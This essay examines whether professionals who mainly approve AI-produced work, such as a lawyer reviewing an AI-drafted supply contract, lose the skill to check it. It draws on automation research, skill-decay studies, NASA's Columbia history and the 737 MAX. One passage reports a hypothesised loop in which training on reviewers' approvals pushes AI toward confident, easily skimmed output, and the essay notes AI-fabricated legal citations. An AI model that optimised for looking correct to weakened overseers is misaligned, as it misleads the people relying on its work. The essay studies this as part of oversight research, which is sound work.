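# Do Professionals Who Only Approve Automated Work Lose the Skill to Check It?

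## What a professional's approval is supposed to guarantee

Doctors, engineers, accountants, programmers and lawyers increasingly work in approval roles, where their main task is to accept, reject or correct work produced by a machine or someone else. The task ends in a sign-off, the recorded approval by which a named person takes responsibility for the work. Critics argue that these roles take away the practice that keeps professionals' judgement sound, so that after some years they can no longer check the work they sign. Opponents reply that checking never depended on that practice, that reviewers miss errors because they lack time and attention, or that better automated checks will make human skill unnecessary. Much of the disagreement depends on what people expect an approval to provide.

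A lawyer has written supply contracts for many years, and one of her clients makes commercial ovens with heating elements bought from another firm. When she drafted a contract herself, she started from an old one, asked the client what could go wrong, and wrote the clauses to suit. This client feared fire, so she wrote an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover what the oven maker has to pay if a faulty element burns down a bakery. The supplier wanted a cap on everything it could owe under the contract. She knew from having written both clauses many times that the cap must carry an exception for the indemnity, because otherwise it would limit the indemnity too. Without the exception, if the cap were a year's purchases, say $200,000, and the oven maker had to pay a bakery $3 million, the oven maker would bear the other $2.8 million.

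Now an AI system writes the draft from the client's emails and the firm's templates. Insurance Business's *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* cites an industry report for 2026 in which 69% of legal professionals said they used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. The lawyer gets forty pages with some passages highlighted for her attention, reads them, makes any changes she wants and clicks "approve". The contract goes to the client under her name. The draft is missing the exception to the cap, but both clauses read well on their own and the software has highlighted neither.

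The oven maker hired a lawyer because it cannot judge the clauses itself. It takes her approval to mean that someone who understands indemnities has checked that this one does what the client asked for.

If the bakery later burns and the oven maker sues over the contract, a court will look at the approval for a different reason, to establish whose work the contract was. The professional who approved it has her name on it, even if software wrote the text. American judges have already held lawyers responsible for their court filings in this way. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, reports that they have sanctioned dozens of attorneys whose filings cited cases that an AI system had made up.

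A lawyer's professional liability policy, according to the ABA Journal, covers claims that the lawyer's negligence or mistakes caused someone else a financial loss. Crawford, who practises insurance law, warns that some carriers now exclude or limit claims connected with AI. Even without such an exclusion, he adds, the insurer may argue that a professional who relied on unverified AI output, without supervising it, did not render a "professional service". It is hard to say how often this will matter. A broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* says that the vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion. But the argument Crawford describes is central to the lawyer's position, because it depends on what she did before she approved the work.

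### Responsibility, the power to stop, and verification

These people all rely on the same one-click approval, but for different things. It may provide a person to hold responsible, someone with the authority to stop the work, or verification, which means examining the work in a way that would reveal a specified error if it were there.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give a longer list of nine roles that a regulator might want a human to play in an automated decision process. These include protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. Three of the roles correspond closely to the functions of the lawyer's signature. The "accountability" role allocates liability or blame, the "resilience" role includes shutting the system down in an emergency, and the "corrective" role covers catching factual errors,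 adjusting a generally sound answer to an unusual situation, and correcting bias. The scholars stress that one person often fills several roles at once and that not all of the roles aim to make the system more accurate. They complain that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely state which role they have in mind.

A professional can be responsible for work without having the skill to check it. A partner who approves the oven contract without opening it is as answerable for it as one who spends the afternoon on it. People can even be held responsible for a fault they had little chance of seeing. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The captain had chosen to run an error-prone new navigation system in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control to one another without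 knowing it. The notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which examines arrangements of this kind from the perspective of computer science and law, points out that such failures are often outside the human's control and warns against using the human as a scapegoat.

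Liability may often make professionals check carefully, but it does not teach them what to check for. A lawyer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to look for a missing exception, but she also needs to know that an exception belongs there.

The power to stop the work can also be separated from skill, though less cleanly. If the lawyer doesn't approve the contract, it goes no further. The oven maker's finance director, who has never read an indemnity, has the same power and may use it because the price has changed or because he has heard that the supplier is going bankrupt. But he can't stop the contract because of the cap, since he lacks the skill to see a problem with it. Stopping work because of an error in it depends on someone checking the work well enough to find the error.

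Verification is the function that needs skill in the field, and it is the one critics and defenders of approval roles disagree about. They also disagree about how much drafting skill it needs. The definition refers to a *specified* error because no examination finds everything. Reading the forty pages for spelling verifies the spelling but not the indemnity. To verify the indemnity, the lawyer has to find the cap, ask which payments it covers, and look for words that exclude the indemnity from it. If she signs off without a check that could have found an error of that sort, her approval is a rubber stamp as far as the indemnity goes. The firm's records will show her name, the date and the word "approved" whether or not she made such a check.

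### Four ways in which the check can fail

Suppose that she approves the contract with the exception still missing. At least four different things may have gone wrong.

She may have lost the skill through disuse, which is what "deskilling" means here. Ten years after she last wrote a contract herself, she may read the indemnity and then the cap, and no longer think to check one against the other. Crootof and colleagues call this "skill fade" when automation causes it.

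The reviewer may also never have had the skill. A younger colleague who joined the firm after the software arrived may read the same pages with the same result, because he has never written an indemnity and so never learned how a cap can affect one. He needs to be taught, since he has no old habits to go back to. People often call this deskilling too, although he hasn't lost any skill.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system did not flag, even when contrary evidence is available. For example, a lawyer who understands caps reaches the clause, sees that the software has not highlighted it, and turns the page without using what she knows to check it. This definition leaves open whether experiments show automation bias to be a common reason for missed errors.

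The remaining possibility is that she has the skill and trusts her judgement but has not followed this case. Researchers who study automated aircraft and power plants call this the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who was only watching the system, or not even watching it, has to take over without knowing how things reached their present state. These researchers often treat loss of skill as part of the same problem, but the two are easier to think about separately. The software has handled six rounds of negotiation that she did not read, so when she notices that the exception is missing, she assumes the client traded it away for a lower price.

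These are all the same disaster for the oven maker, and the only way to distinguish them is to ask what the reviewer could have done under other conditions.

| Why the error got through | Could the reviewer find it in a fresh contract with the software switched off? | Could the reviewer have found it in the past? | Would reading the whole negotiation have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | No | Yes | No |
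| Skill never acquired | No | No | No |
| Automation bias | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Out of the loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Real cases will not fit the table's categories as neatly. A lawyer who suspects that her drafting skills have declined may rely on the software's highlights for that reason, and so suffer from both deskilling and automation bias. The distinctions still matter in practice, because giving lawyers more time to read the negotiation helps a reviewer who is out of the loop but does very little for one who has forgotten how caps work.

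### Licence, currency and unaided performance

The lawyer's licence would not reveal any of this. It is a credential, which records that she once met a standard and may practise, and it stays valid even if she drafts nothing for years. It does not measure her currency, which is how closely her working knowledge matches current practice in the field. A retired colleague who has given up his licence may be more current than she is, if he still reads the cases and drafts for friends.

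A professional can also lose currency without deskilling if she does not keep up with changes in her field. The lawyer might still draft as fluently as ever, but in the manner of a decade ago, even though the courts have since changed how they read clauses that limit liability. Conversely, someone who reads every new judgment on indemnities and can lecture on them may still be unable to draft an indemnity. People can also lose technical currency when they are promoted from doing the work to directing or approving it, which is called managerial drift.

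With the software, the lawyer may produce more contracts than she ever did, and better ones. This is the joint performance of the lawyer and the software. Her unaided performance is how well she does the task without it. Joint performance can rise year after year while unaided performance falls, and nobody who looks only at finished contracts will notice, because the lawyer and the software produced them together.

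Her unaided performance matters because the firm asked her to approve the drafts in case they were wrong, and the software can't help her with the very point it got wrong. A firm that only wants good contracts on an ordinary day may not need to care about it. But working unaided differs from reviewing. A lawyer working unaided knows she has a blank page to fill, while a lawyer reviewing a bad draft sees fluent, confidently worded text that happens to be missing eleven words. A test with the software switched off can therefore show whether she still has the knowledge, but not whether she would use it on an ordinary afternoon with the draft in front of her.

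### Where the word comes from

"Deskilling" used to have a broader meaning than it has here. One reference entry treats the word as a summary of the ideas of Harry Braverman, who trained as a coppersmith and later ran a socialist publishing house. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) argued that employers under capitalism take the planning of work away from the people who carry it out. Braverman drew on the writings of Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", in which managers study how craftsmen work, keep that knowledge in the planning office, and send back simple instructions. Conception and execution become "separate spheres of work", and employers can hire people who need less training, at lower wages. By skill, Braverman meant craft mastery, which combined knowledge of materials and processes with a practised hand and took an apprentice four to seven years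 to acquire.

Braverman wrote about the working class as a whole, over generations. The usual objection, also recorded in the entry on *de-skilling*, is that national statistics tend not to support his argument, since some skilled occupations disappear while others become more demanding and new ones appear. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) replies that many readers have attributed to him a simple story of ever more menial labour, which he rejected.

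The narrower meaning concerns what a worker can do, so it does not depend on who wins that argument. In Braverman's account, a coppersmith may keep all his skills and still lose his job to a lower-paid man at a machine. The lawyer keeps her title, pay and licence, but may lose some of her own ability. That loss would be the same whether her firm bought the software to cheapen her labour or to let her go home at six.

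The lawyer who approves contracts belongs to what Braverman described as the planning office, where managers devise, test, check and inspect the work. He took it for granted that knowledge collects there as the shop floor loses it. Her critics fear that people in the office can lose skill too, once a machine both plans and executes the work and leaves her only the inspection.

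## The case that approval roles wear away the skill behind them

The fear predates software that drafts contracts. By the early 1980s, many factories and power stations had handed routine control to computers, and people who used to run the plant by hand now watched it run. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, asked what those people would be able to do when the computer failed. Bainbridge noticed that designers automated a plant because they thought its operators were unreliable, then left the operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators still had to monitor the automatic system and take over if it went wrong.

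Bainbridge argued that control skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may be a beginner again after a long spell of monitoring. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and sends the output swinging around the target. When an operator who is out of practice takes the controls, he can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsiness. He is also probably taking over because something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal operation.

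Knowledge also fades when people don't use it. Bainbridge's example was a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and then forgotten. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked, and they gain little from classroom teaching without that practice. The people who monitored the first automated plants had already learned by running them manually. They were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. A good safety record under the first monitors is therefore weak evidence of how their successors will do. In the law firm, the lawyer who drafted contracts for years before the software came is one of the first monitors, and her younger colleague is one of the successors.

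Checking the computer's decisions is difficult even for an operator whose skills are fresh. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asked the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

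Most of this argument is reasoning rather than measurement. Bainbridge drew on studies that compared experienced operators with beginners, but did not track how any operator's skill changed over the years. The operators also had to act fast, sometimes within seconds, while the lawyer has hours. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed.

### How a reviewer could lose the skill without noticing

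Writers have since applied the argument about control rooms to office work. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article, also uses a lawyer as its example. It describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and raises the question of when she would lose the feel for a strategic omission. The article doesn't say when, but the oven contract illustrates how the loss could happen.

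The firm gives the software the ordinary contracts first, because they are the easiest to automate, and the lawyer keeps the unusual ones. This takes away the contracts she practised on, even though it looks like a sensible use of an expensive lawyer. She thinks of the exception to the cap in an unusual deal because she has written it into dozens of ordinary ones.

She also stops learning from her own mistakes. When she drafted an indemnity badly, a partner struck it out or the other side took advantage of it, and she remembered. If the software drafts one badly, someone changes the template. And she loses touch with her field, since she no longer has to look up the latest judgments before she writes a clause. The new wording appears in the draft without the reason for it.

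Professionals who only approve automated work lose some knowledge they would have picked up incidentally by doing it themselves. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI model Claude, interviewed its own technical staff. One said that when you track down a hard fault in a program yourself, you read a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help with the fault but teaches you how the system works. The employee said this happens much less with Claude, which goes straight to the problem.

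The lawyer may still feel as competent as before, since the contracts that leave her desk are still good. She understands each draft as she reads it and can easily mistake that for being able to write it, and nothing in her working day shows her the difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers similarly assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

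Then the reviewer makes fewer corrections. Suppose that in the first year the software makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 contracts and she catches 8 of them. Five years later, the software makes a serious error in only 5 of every 100, but she catches just 2. The firm sees her corrections fall from 8 to 2 and concludes that the software is four times as reliable. It is only twice as reliable, and the number of bad contracts reaching clients has risen from 2 to 3. If the firm responds by giving her less time for each contract and giving the software harder ones, she gets even less practice.

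Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, think the loop could extend to the software itself. They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own but need a person's approval for some of them. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to the models' output. If a reviewer approves anything that reads smoothly, and the developer counts her approval as a success, training may push the system towards confident summaries that are easy to skim. The researchers summarise the whole process as "oversight degrades the overseer", but they call this effect on the software a potential feedback loop and offer no case in which it has happened.

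That slogan covers several different problems. The position paper reviews other people's studies and moves between tiredness, automation bias, losing track of what the agent is doing, and loss of skill. A reviewer who is merely tired of clicking "approve" may be fine the next morning. Some of the evidence is also only loosely related to the claim. The paper cites early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these findings don't show whether those people had become worse at finding errors.

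Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a multi-step plan is still running. This is a good reason to expect reviewers to be overloaded, but a weaker one to expect their skill to fade.

The World Economic Forum article infers that better AI weakens oversight, because people hand over more work and practise less. It bases this on a set of doctoral-level science questions, on which the best AI model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026, while human experts score roughly 65%. The scores show how quickly machines have improved, but nobody measured what happened to the reviewers. The article's only human error rate, about 55% in some flight-simulator scenarios, comes from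 studies of automation bias in professional pilots who had the information they needed in front of them.

### What engineers say about their own skills

Programmers at AI companies were among the first professionals to work this way. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. One estimated that the job had shifted by 70% or more towards reviewing and revising code rather than writing it.

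The company's researchers describe a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may weaken as people use Claude. One employee worried about this much more than about being able to work alone, because weaker skills would make it harder to use AI safely on the tasks that mattered. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior might, and said only someone with experience would recognise the problem. A senior engineer mostly used Claude where they already knew what the right answer looked like. They had learned that "the hard way", and would have been more worried as a junior. This engineer is an example of the first monitors Bainbridge described, who check automated work using skills they gained by doing it themselves.

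Other staff disagreed, for different reasons. One said that trying out ideas faster had sped up learning. Another had lost only lesser skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third accepted that the skills were going but thought they would come back if needed, adding "I just don't need them anymore!" A fourth rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will one day go back to the way it was.

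All of this is self-reported, and Anthropic didn't test whether its engineers had become worse at writing code or finding errors in it. The respondents were volunteers, they were not anonymous, and they worked for the company that sells Claude. That probably biased them in the product's favor, so their worries may deserve more trust than their praise. But people who think their skills have declined can be wrong, and if the argument about false confidence is correct, people whose skills have declined may not notice.

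Anthropic measured how its staff used Claude's coding tool by comparing records from February and August 2025. The longest run of actions the tool took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and the number of times a person stepped in during a session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The company rated the later tasks as slightly harder. These changes fit the first step of the argument, in which the machine takes over the practice, but they don't show that anyone's skill had fallen. The staff were also doing more than approving the tool's work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and some solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills.

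### How fast unused skill fades

Psychologists have measured the loss of unused skill for over a century, mostly without any automation involved. Usually they train people on a task, test them, keep them away from it for a while, and test them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 such results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was about 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person then scored lower than about nine in ten people had at the end of training.

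That figure comes from only three results, and about half of the data came from gaps of a week or less. The losses don't grow steadily with time. People retested after one to three months had lost 0.65 standard deviations on average, while those retested within a week had lost about 1.0. Since waiting longer does not improve memory, the studies with longer gaps must have differed in other ways, such as the tasks they used. Arthur and colleagues therefore also compared types of task and test with all gaps combined.

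| Comparison | Faded more | Faded less |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Cognitive, 1.15 | Physical, 0.75 |
| What the test scored | Accuracy, 1.00 | Speed, 0.32 |
| How the test worked | Recall, 0.96 | Recognition, 0.85 |
| Setting of the task | Artificial, 0.98 | Natural, 0.93 |

*Average loss in standard deviations*

Contract review depends mostly on the kinds of skill that fade more, because it is mental work and the client cares more about whether the indemnity is right than how quickly the lawyer read it. It also requires recall, which holds up slightly less well than recognition. If the exception to a liability cap is missing, the lawyer has to remember that it should be there.

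A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports and gives the clearest estimates of how fast skills fade. Without practice, people lost half the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half the speed they had gained after about 13 months. These figures cover only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, so they don't directly apply to what lawyers and accountants need, such as knowing that a cap needs an exception. Tatel's 2023 dissertation on the same subject, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, excluded even reciting a procedure aloud.

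Some of Tatel's other results are more encouraging for professionals. People kept their accuracy better on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and tended to keep complex skills better than simple ones. Occasional chances to perform the task also slowed the loss of accuracy. Skill can start to return during a retest, so Tatel used only the first attempt where possible. This recovery gives some support to the engineer who expected lost skills to come back. It helps the lawyer less, because she doesn't know in advance which contract she needs to practice for.

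*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate analysis that combined 111 results on workplace training, is the closest match to office work. The average loss was smaller, at 0.38 standard deviations, and had no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap. Skills faded most on tasks with moderate mental demands and very little physical effort, which describes much desk work.

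Even there, most of the people had learned a skill in a training course, whereas the lawyer has drafted contracts for years. Earlier reviews cited by Arthur and colleagues treat practice beyond basic competence as the best protection against forgetting, although Arthur and colleagues had too little data of their own to conclude much about it. The research is also about people who stopped using a skill altogether, but the lawyer still reads indemnities every day. If that counts as practice, her skill may fade slowly or not at all, but the research on disuse doesn't show whether it counts.

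### The four claims the argument needs

To conclude that approval roles destroy the ability to verify, a critic has to defend all of the following claims.

1. **Unaided skill falls.** People who mainly approve work must get worse at doing it without the machine. If reading drafts keeps the lawyer in practice, the argument fails here. Studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance test this more directly than the research on disuse.

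2. **Verification needs that skill.** Plenty of people can hear a wrong note in a tune they couldn't play. If the lawyer can spot a defective indemnity long after she has lost the ability to draft one, her drafting skill can fade without harm to the oven maker.

3. **Lost skill causes missed errors, and not only lack of time or attention.** A lawyer with forty contracts to approve by Friday will miss things however well she drafts. If overload explains nearly all the errors, the firm should give her fewer contracts, and sending her back to drafting would achieve little.

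4. **Human verification is still needed.** Another program might compare caps with indemnities more reliably than any lawyer. In that case she could say of her drafting what the engineer said of coding, that she doesn't need it any more, and the oven maker would have no reason to mind.

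## The comparison with managers and regulators who stop doing technical work

People were approving work they no longer did themselves long before software could do it. Companies promote good engineers to jobs approving other people's designs. Governments send their own engineers to check the companies that build their rockets. Aviation regulators certify aircraft they did not design. If approving work without doing it weakens the ability to judge it, some of these people should have lost that ability, and their employers have had decades to notice.

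### Engineers who became managers

By the mid-1960s American companies feared that their engineers' knowledge was going out of date, which they called obsolescence. Ferdinand (1966) complained that employers had rushed into remedial programmes without first establishing what the problem was, and tried to sort obsolescence into types. The essay is based largely on twenty long interviews, which are enough to distinguish kinds of decline but not to show how common each is.

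Margulies and Raia (1967), in *Scientists, Engineers, and Technological Obsolescence*, reported on interviews with 290 scientists and engineers in research and development. The companies that loaded them with paperwork and limited their access to colleagues got the least innovation from them, even when the companies also tried to educate them. Thompson, Kopelman and Dalton (1974), in *Careers*, similarly warned older engineers that taking a few evening classes or keeping up with the technical literature would not be enough.

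This supports the critics of approval roles. Managers spend most of their day on paperwork, and if classes and journals can't replace technical work, an engineer promoted to manager will fall out of date even if he keeps studying. But Margulies and Raia studied innovation, not verification. An engineer who hasn't had a new idea in ten years may still see at once that a bracket is going to crack. The cause could also run the other way, since inventive people tend to leave companies that give them a lot of paperwork.

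It is hard to measure how much technical skill managers lose, because companies don't promote people at random. Suppose a company tests its engineers at age 35 on finding faults in designs. It promotes a group who average 80 out of 100 and keeps a group who average 60 in design work. At 50 it tests everyone again, and both groups average 60. The managers look no worse than the working engineers, although they have lost 20 points and the engineers have lost none. If the company had instead promoted people who were good with clients but mediocre at design, the managers would score lower than the engineers at 50 without having forgotten anything. To separate loss from selection, researchers have to test the same people before and after promotion rather than rely on interviews.

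There is better evidence on whether a boss's technical knowledge matters to the people below. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being*, found that a boss's technical competence was the strongest predictor of a worker's job satisfaction. An HR blog post, Evil HR Lady's *The key to making employees happier* (2014), quotes two of their survey questions: whether the supervisor knew their own job well, and whether the supervisor could do the worker's job if the worker were away. The second is close to a question about the boss's unaided performance.

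Selection is a problem here too. Cheerful workers may rate their bosses generously, and a well-run firm may both attract competent bosses and treat its staff decently. The economists partly addressed this by following the same workers over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between people, such as temperament. Among workers who stayed in the same job and workplace, well-being tended to rise when the supervisor's competence rose. This method can't remove the effect of things that change, since someone having a good year may start to think better of both the job and the boss. In an earlier version of the paper, Goodall and her co-authors wrote that a newly competent supervisor "greatly improves" a worker's well-being, but in the published abstract they reported only that the two are associated.

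Employees' satisfaction also doesn't measure how well a boss checks their work. They may like working for a boss who knows the job because she sets sensible deadlines, whether or not she catches more of their mistakes. Their satisfaction doesn't show whether her knowledge has faded since she stopped doing the job, either. The research on expert bosses gives employers a reason to care about managerial drift, but it does not show that drift happens.

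### A client that built rockets in order to judge rocket builders

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which developed the Saturn rockets that took astronauts to the Moon, set out to prevent this drift. Its engineers came from the Army in 1960 and brought the "arsenal system", in which government employees designed, built and tested hardware themselves instead of mainly supervising contractors. According to NASA's *Origins of Marshall Space Flight Center* (2023), no company had bid to make the Army's Redstone missile, so the Army's laboratories designed and built the first 17 and trained staff from the car maker Chrysler before handing over the work.

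Wernher von Braun, who ran Marshall, thought in-house work kept senior officials' knowledge current and their judgement sharp "by keeping their hands dirty at the work bench", according to *The Center in the Saturn Years*, a chapter of the same NASA history. *Managing Saturn*, a chapter of another NASA history, gives the closeness of managers and engineers as one of the main reasons Marshall managed the Saturn programme well.

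Building things gave Marshall's engineers a "yardstick" for contractors' prices. Karl Heimburg, who ran the test laboratory, recalled companies quoting three times what a job should have cost, and Marshall replying that it would do the manufacturing itself. This fits the strict definition of verification, because the specified error was an inflated price, which a buyer who had never made the part would have had trouble spotting.

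Marshall's staff called their supervision of contractors "penetration". They wrote detailed design requirements, then stationed people in the contractors' plants to watch the manufacturing. At the height of the Saturn programme, up to a tenth of Marshall's workforce did this, and they often knew more about a company's product than its own management did. When Marshall took over the contract for the Centaur rocket from the Air Force, it assigned 140 people to a job the Air Force had done with 8. NASA's headquarters sometimes wanted Marshall to trust its contractors more, but when the head of NASA visited, Marshall's engineers showed a rag they had found inside a rocket engine.

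The examples of the rag and the 140-person team also make it hard to say how much hands-on work contributed. A team of 140 will find more than a team of 8 even if nobody on it has ever built a rocket, and anyone who looks inside an engine can recognise a rag. Marshall also did extensive testing, which took up half of the Saturn project's labour and materials. Contractors had to send hardware to Huntsville for testing even when they had already tested it themselves. Most of the praise for the system comes from people who worked in it. Their recollections are good evidence that making things helped them check certain kinds of work, such as a price or a manufacturing method, but weaker evidence that an engineer who had stopped making things would have missed what they found.

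### What NASA lost before the Columbia accident

Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Marshall Space Flight Center* describes how, in the Space Shuttle years, the centre went from developing hardware to mainly overseeing the companies that developed it. NASA's workforce there fell from 7,327 in 1965 to less than half that by the mid-1990s.

In 1996 NASA went further and gave much of the day-to-day running of the Shuttle to one company, United Space Alliance, which Lockheed Martin and Rockwell owned jointly. The Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers the contract as well as the accident, and is the fullest official account of what happens to a technical organisation when it moves from doing work to approving it.

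In 1995 an advisory committee told NASA that the Shuttle was mature enough to fly with considerably less NASA oversight. Until then, a government team and a contractor team at Kennedy Space Center had checked each other's engineering. José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton that NASA's plan to remove these checks was the biggest threat to crews since the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA signed the contract anyway. The company took over "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA kept "insight", its term for following the work through reviews and performance measures. NASA also cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half.

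| NASA's own staff on the Shuttle | 1993 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 120 | 12 (in 2003) |
| Johnson Space Center | 1,330 | 738 |
| Marshall Space Flight Center | 874 | 337 |
| Kennedy Space Center | 1,373 | 615 |

The Board concluded that the contract had "eroded" NASA's in-house engineering. By its account, experienced engineers changed jobs, NASA came to depend on contractors for technical support, and the job of monitoring them grew. NASA then filled the monitoring posts with less experienced engineers. A union that represents NASA engineers similarly complained in SpaceNews that contractors had taken the hands-on work and left young staff without enough mentors to teach them how to oversee it. The union had its members' jobs to defend, but the Board reached much the same view without that interest.

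NASA lost skill because the people who had it left and their successors never acquired it. The move to contracting caused this loss, but it isn't deskilling, because it doesn't require any engineer to have forgotten anything. If the law firm's experience is like NASA's, the lawyer who used to draft contracts will be less of a problem than the colleague who takes over when she retires.

It is much harder to say how far this loss contributed to the accident. Nearly 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers at Boeing, one of the contractors, estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. Boeing had recently moved this task from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to move. Columbia's flight was the first the Houston engineers analysed without guidance from California.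 The foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to model, and nobody in Houston asked the California engineers whether the model still applied.

This part of the Columbia story best supports the critics. Inexperienced people relied on a computer model in a case it didn't fit, and NASA's safety staff did not step in. A summary slide included a warning, at the very bottom, that the conditions were well outside the test data, but the managers who saw the slide were satisfied. Someone with a working knowledge of such models might have disregarded the rest of the slide because of that line. But the Houston engineers were doing the analysis themselves, and Boeing had not finished training them, so they had not lost a skill by approving work.

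Elsewhere in NASA, engineers had the skill to check but no power to act, and their skill made no difference. They worried about the wing from the day after launch. NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of it in orbit, but the programme's managers declined to get them. The Board remarked that the engineers had to prove the Shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it. The managers had the power to act but were not looking for a problem, and they were trying to keep to a February 2004 launch date for a part of the International Space Station.

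Something similar had happened before the flight, when foam struck another Shuttle in October 2002 and NASA held a review to decide whether the next one could launch. Linda Ham, who later chaired the management team for Columbia's mission, attended the review and did not challenge the argument for flying. While Columbia was in orbit, she went back to that argument and wrote to a colleague: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The Board took this as an admission that NASA had rubber-stamped the decision. But Ham could tell that the argument was bad once she had a reason to read it closely, so an inability to judge it probably wasn't why she stayed quiet at the review.

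The history also only partly supports blaming the contract. Marshall had kept its own contracts, including the one for the external tank, from being transferred to United Space Alliance, so the foam came off hardware that Marshall still managed directly, though with far fewer people. The Board also found most of the same failings in the loss of Challenger, which happened ten years before NASA signed the contract. The night before that launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying in the cold, and NASA managers argued with them. Marshall had already turned towards overseeing contractors by then, so Challenger is not a clean test. The Board blamed both accidents largely on tight schedules and budgets, and on a habit of deferring to rank and procedure instead of to the engineers.

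For comparison, the Board looked at organisations with better safety records. The US Navy's reactor programme had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It regularly moves key headquarters staff into field posts to keep them familiar with operations and maintenance, which is close to what von Braun intended.

The Board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, and this example counts against the critics. Its engineers certify that Air Force rockets are ready to launch but don't manufacture them. Before signing, they do their own engineering review of the preparations, and the organisation also does system design. If the Board was right about how well this works, people can keep the skill to check things they don't build, provided the checking is itself demanding technical work. A lawyer works in roughly this way if she independently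 lists every payment the cap ought to exclude and then compares her list with the draft, but not if she only reads the draft and clicks "approve".

### A regulator that delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and made this arrangement notorious. People now often cite the MAX as an example of what happens when the approver no longer understands the work.

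The official findings are more mixed. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness about the aircraft by its managers, and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, which may have affected its tone towards the company and the agency, but it distinguishes between these causes.

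Boeing made the technical assumptions itself. Some of them concerned how quickly pilots would respond, according to the trade magazine Business Jet Traveler. The engineers who made these assumptions designed aircraft for a living, so doing technical work did not prevent them from making mistakes.

Missing information is a different problem from missing skill. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reported that congressional investigators found deception by Boeing as well as engineering failures. Even an FAA examiner with perfect knowledge of flight controls can't assess a feature if the manufacturer hasn't explained what it does. That examiner is out of the loop, in the sense used for the oven contract, and the remedy is for the manufacturer to disclose the missing information.

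Commercial pressure is a separate problem, and delegation makes it part of the approver's own job. A Senate Commerce Committee document describes a Mr Kucera, who had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing the same engines to pass. He understood the engines well but had a conflict of interest. The committee also described "relentless" schedule pressure on MAX production staff and criticized companies for ignoring line engineers with technical expertise.

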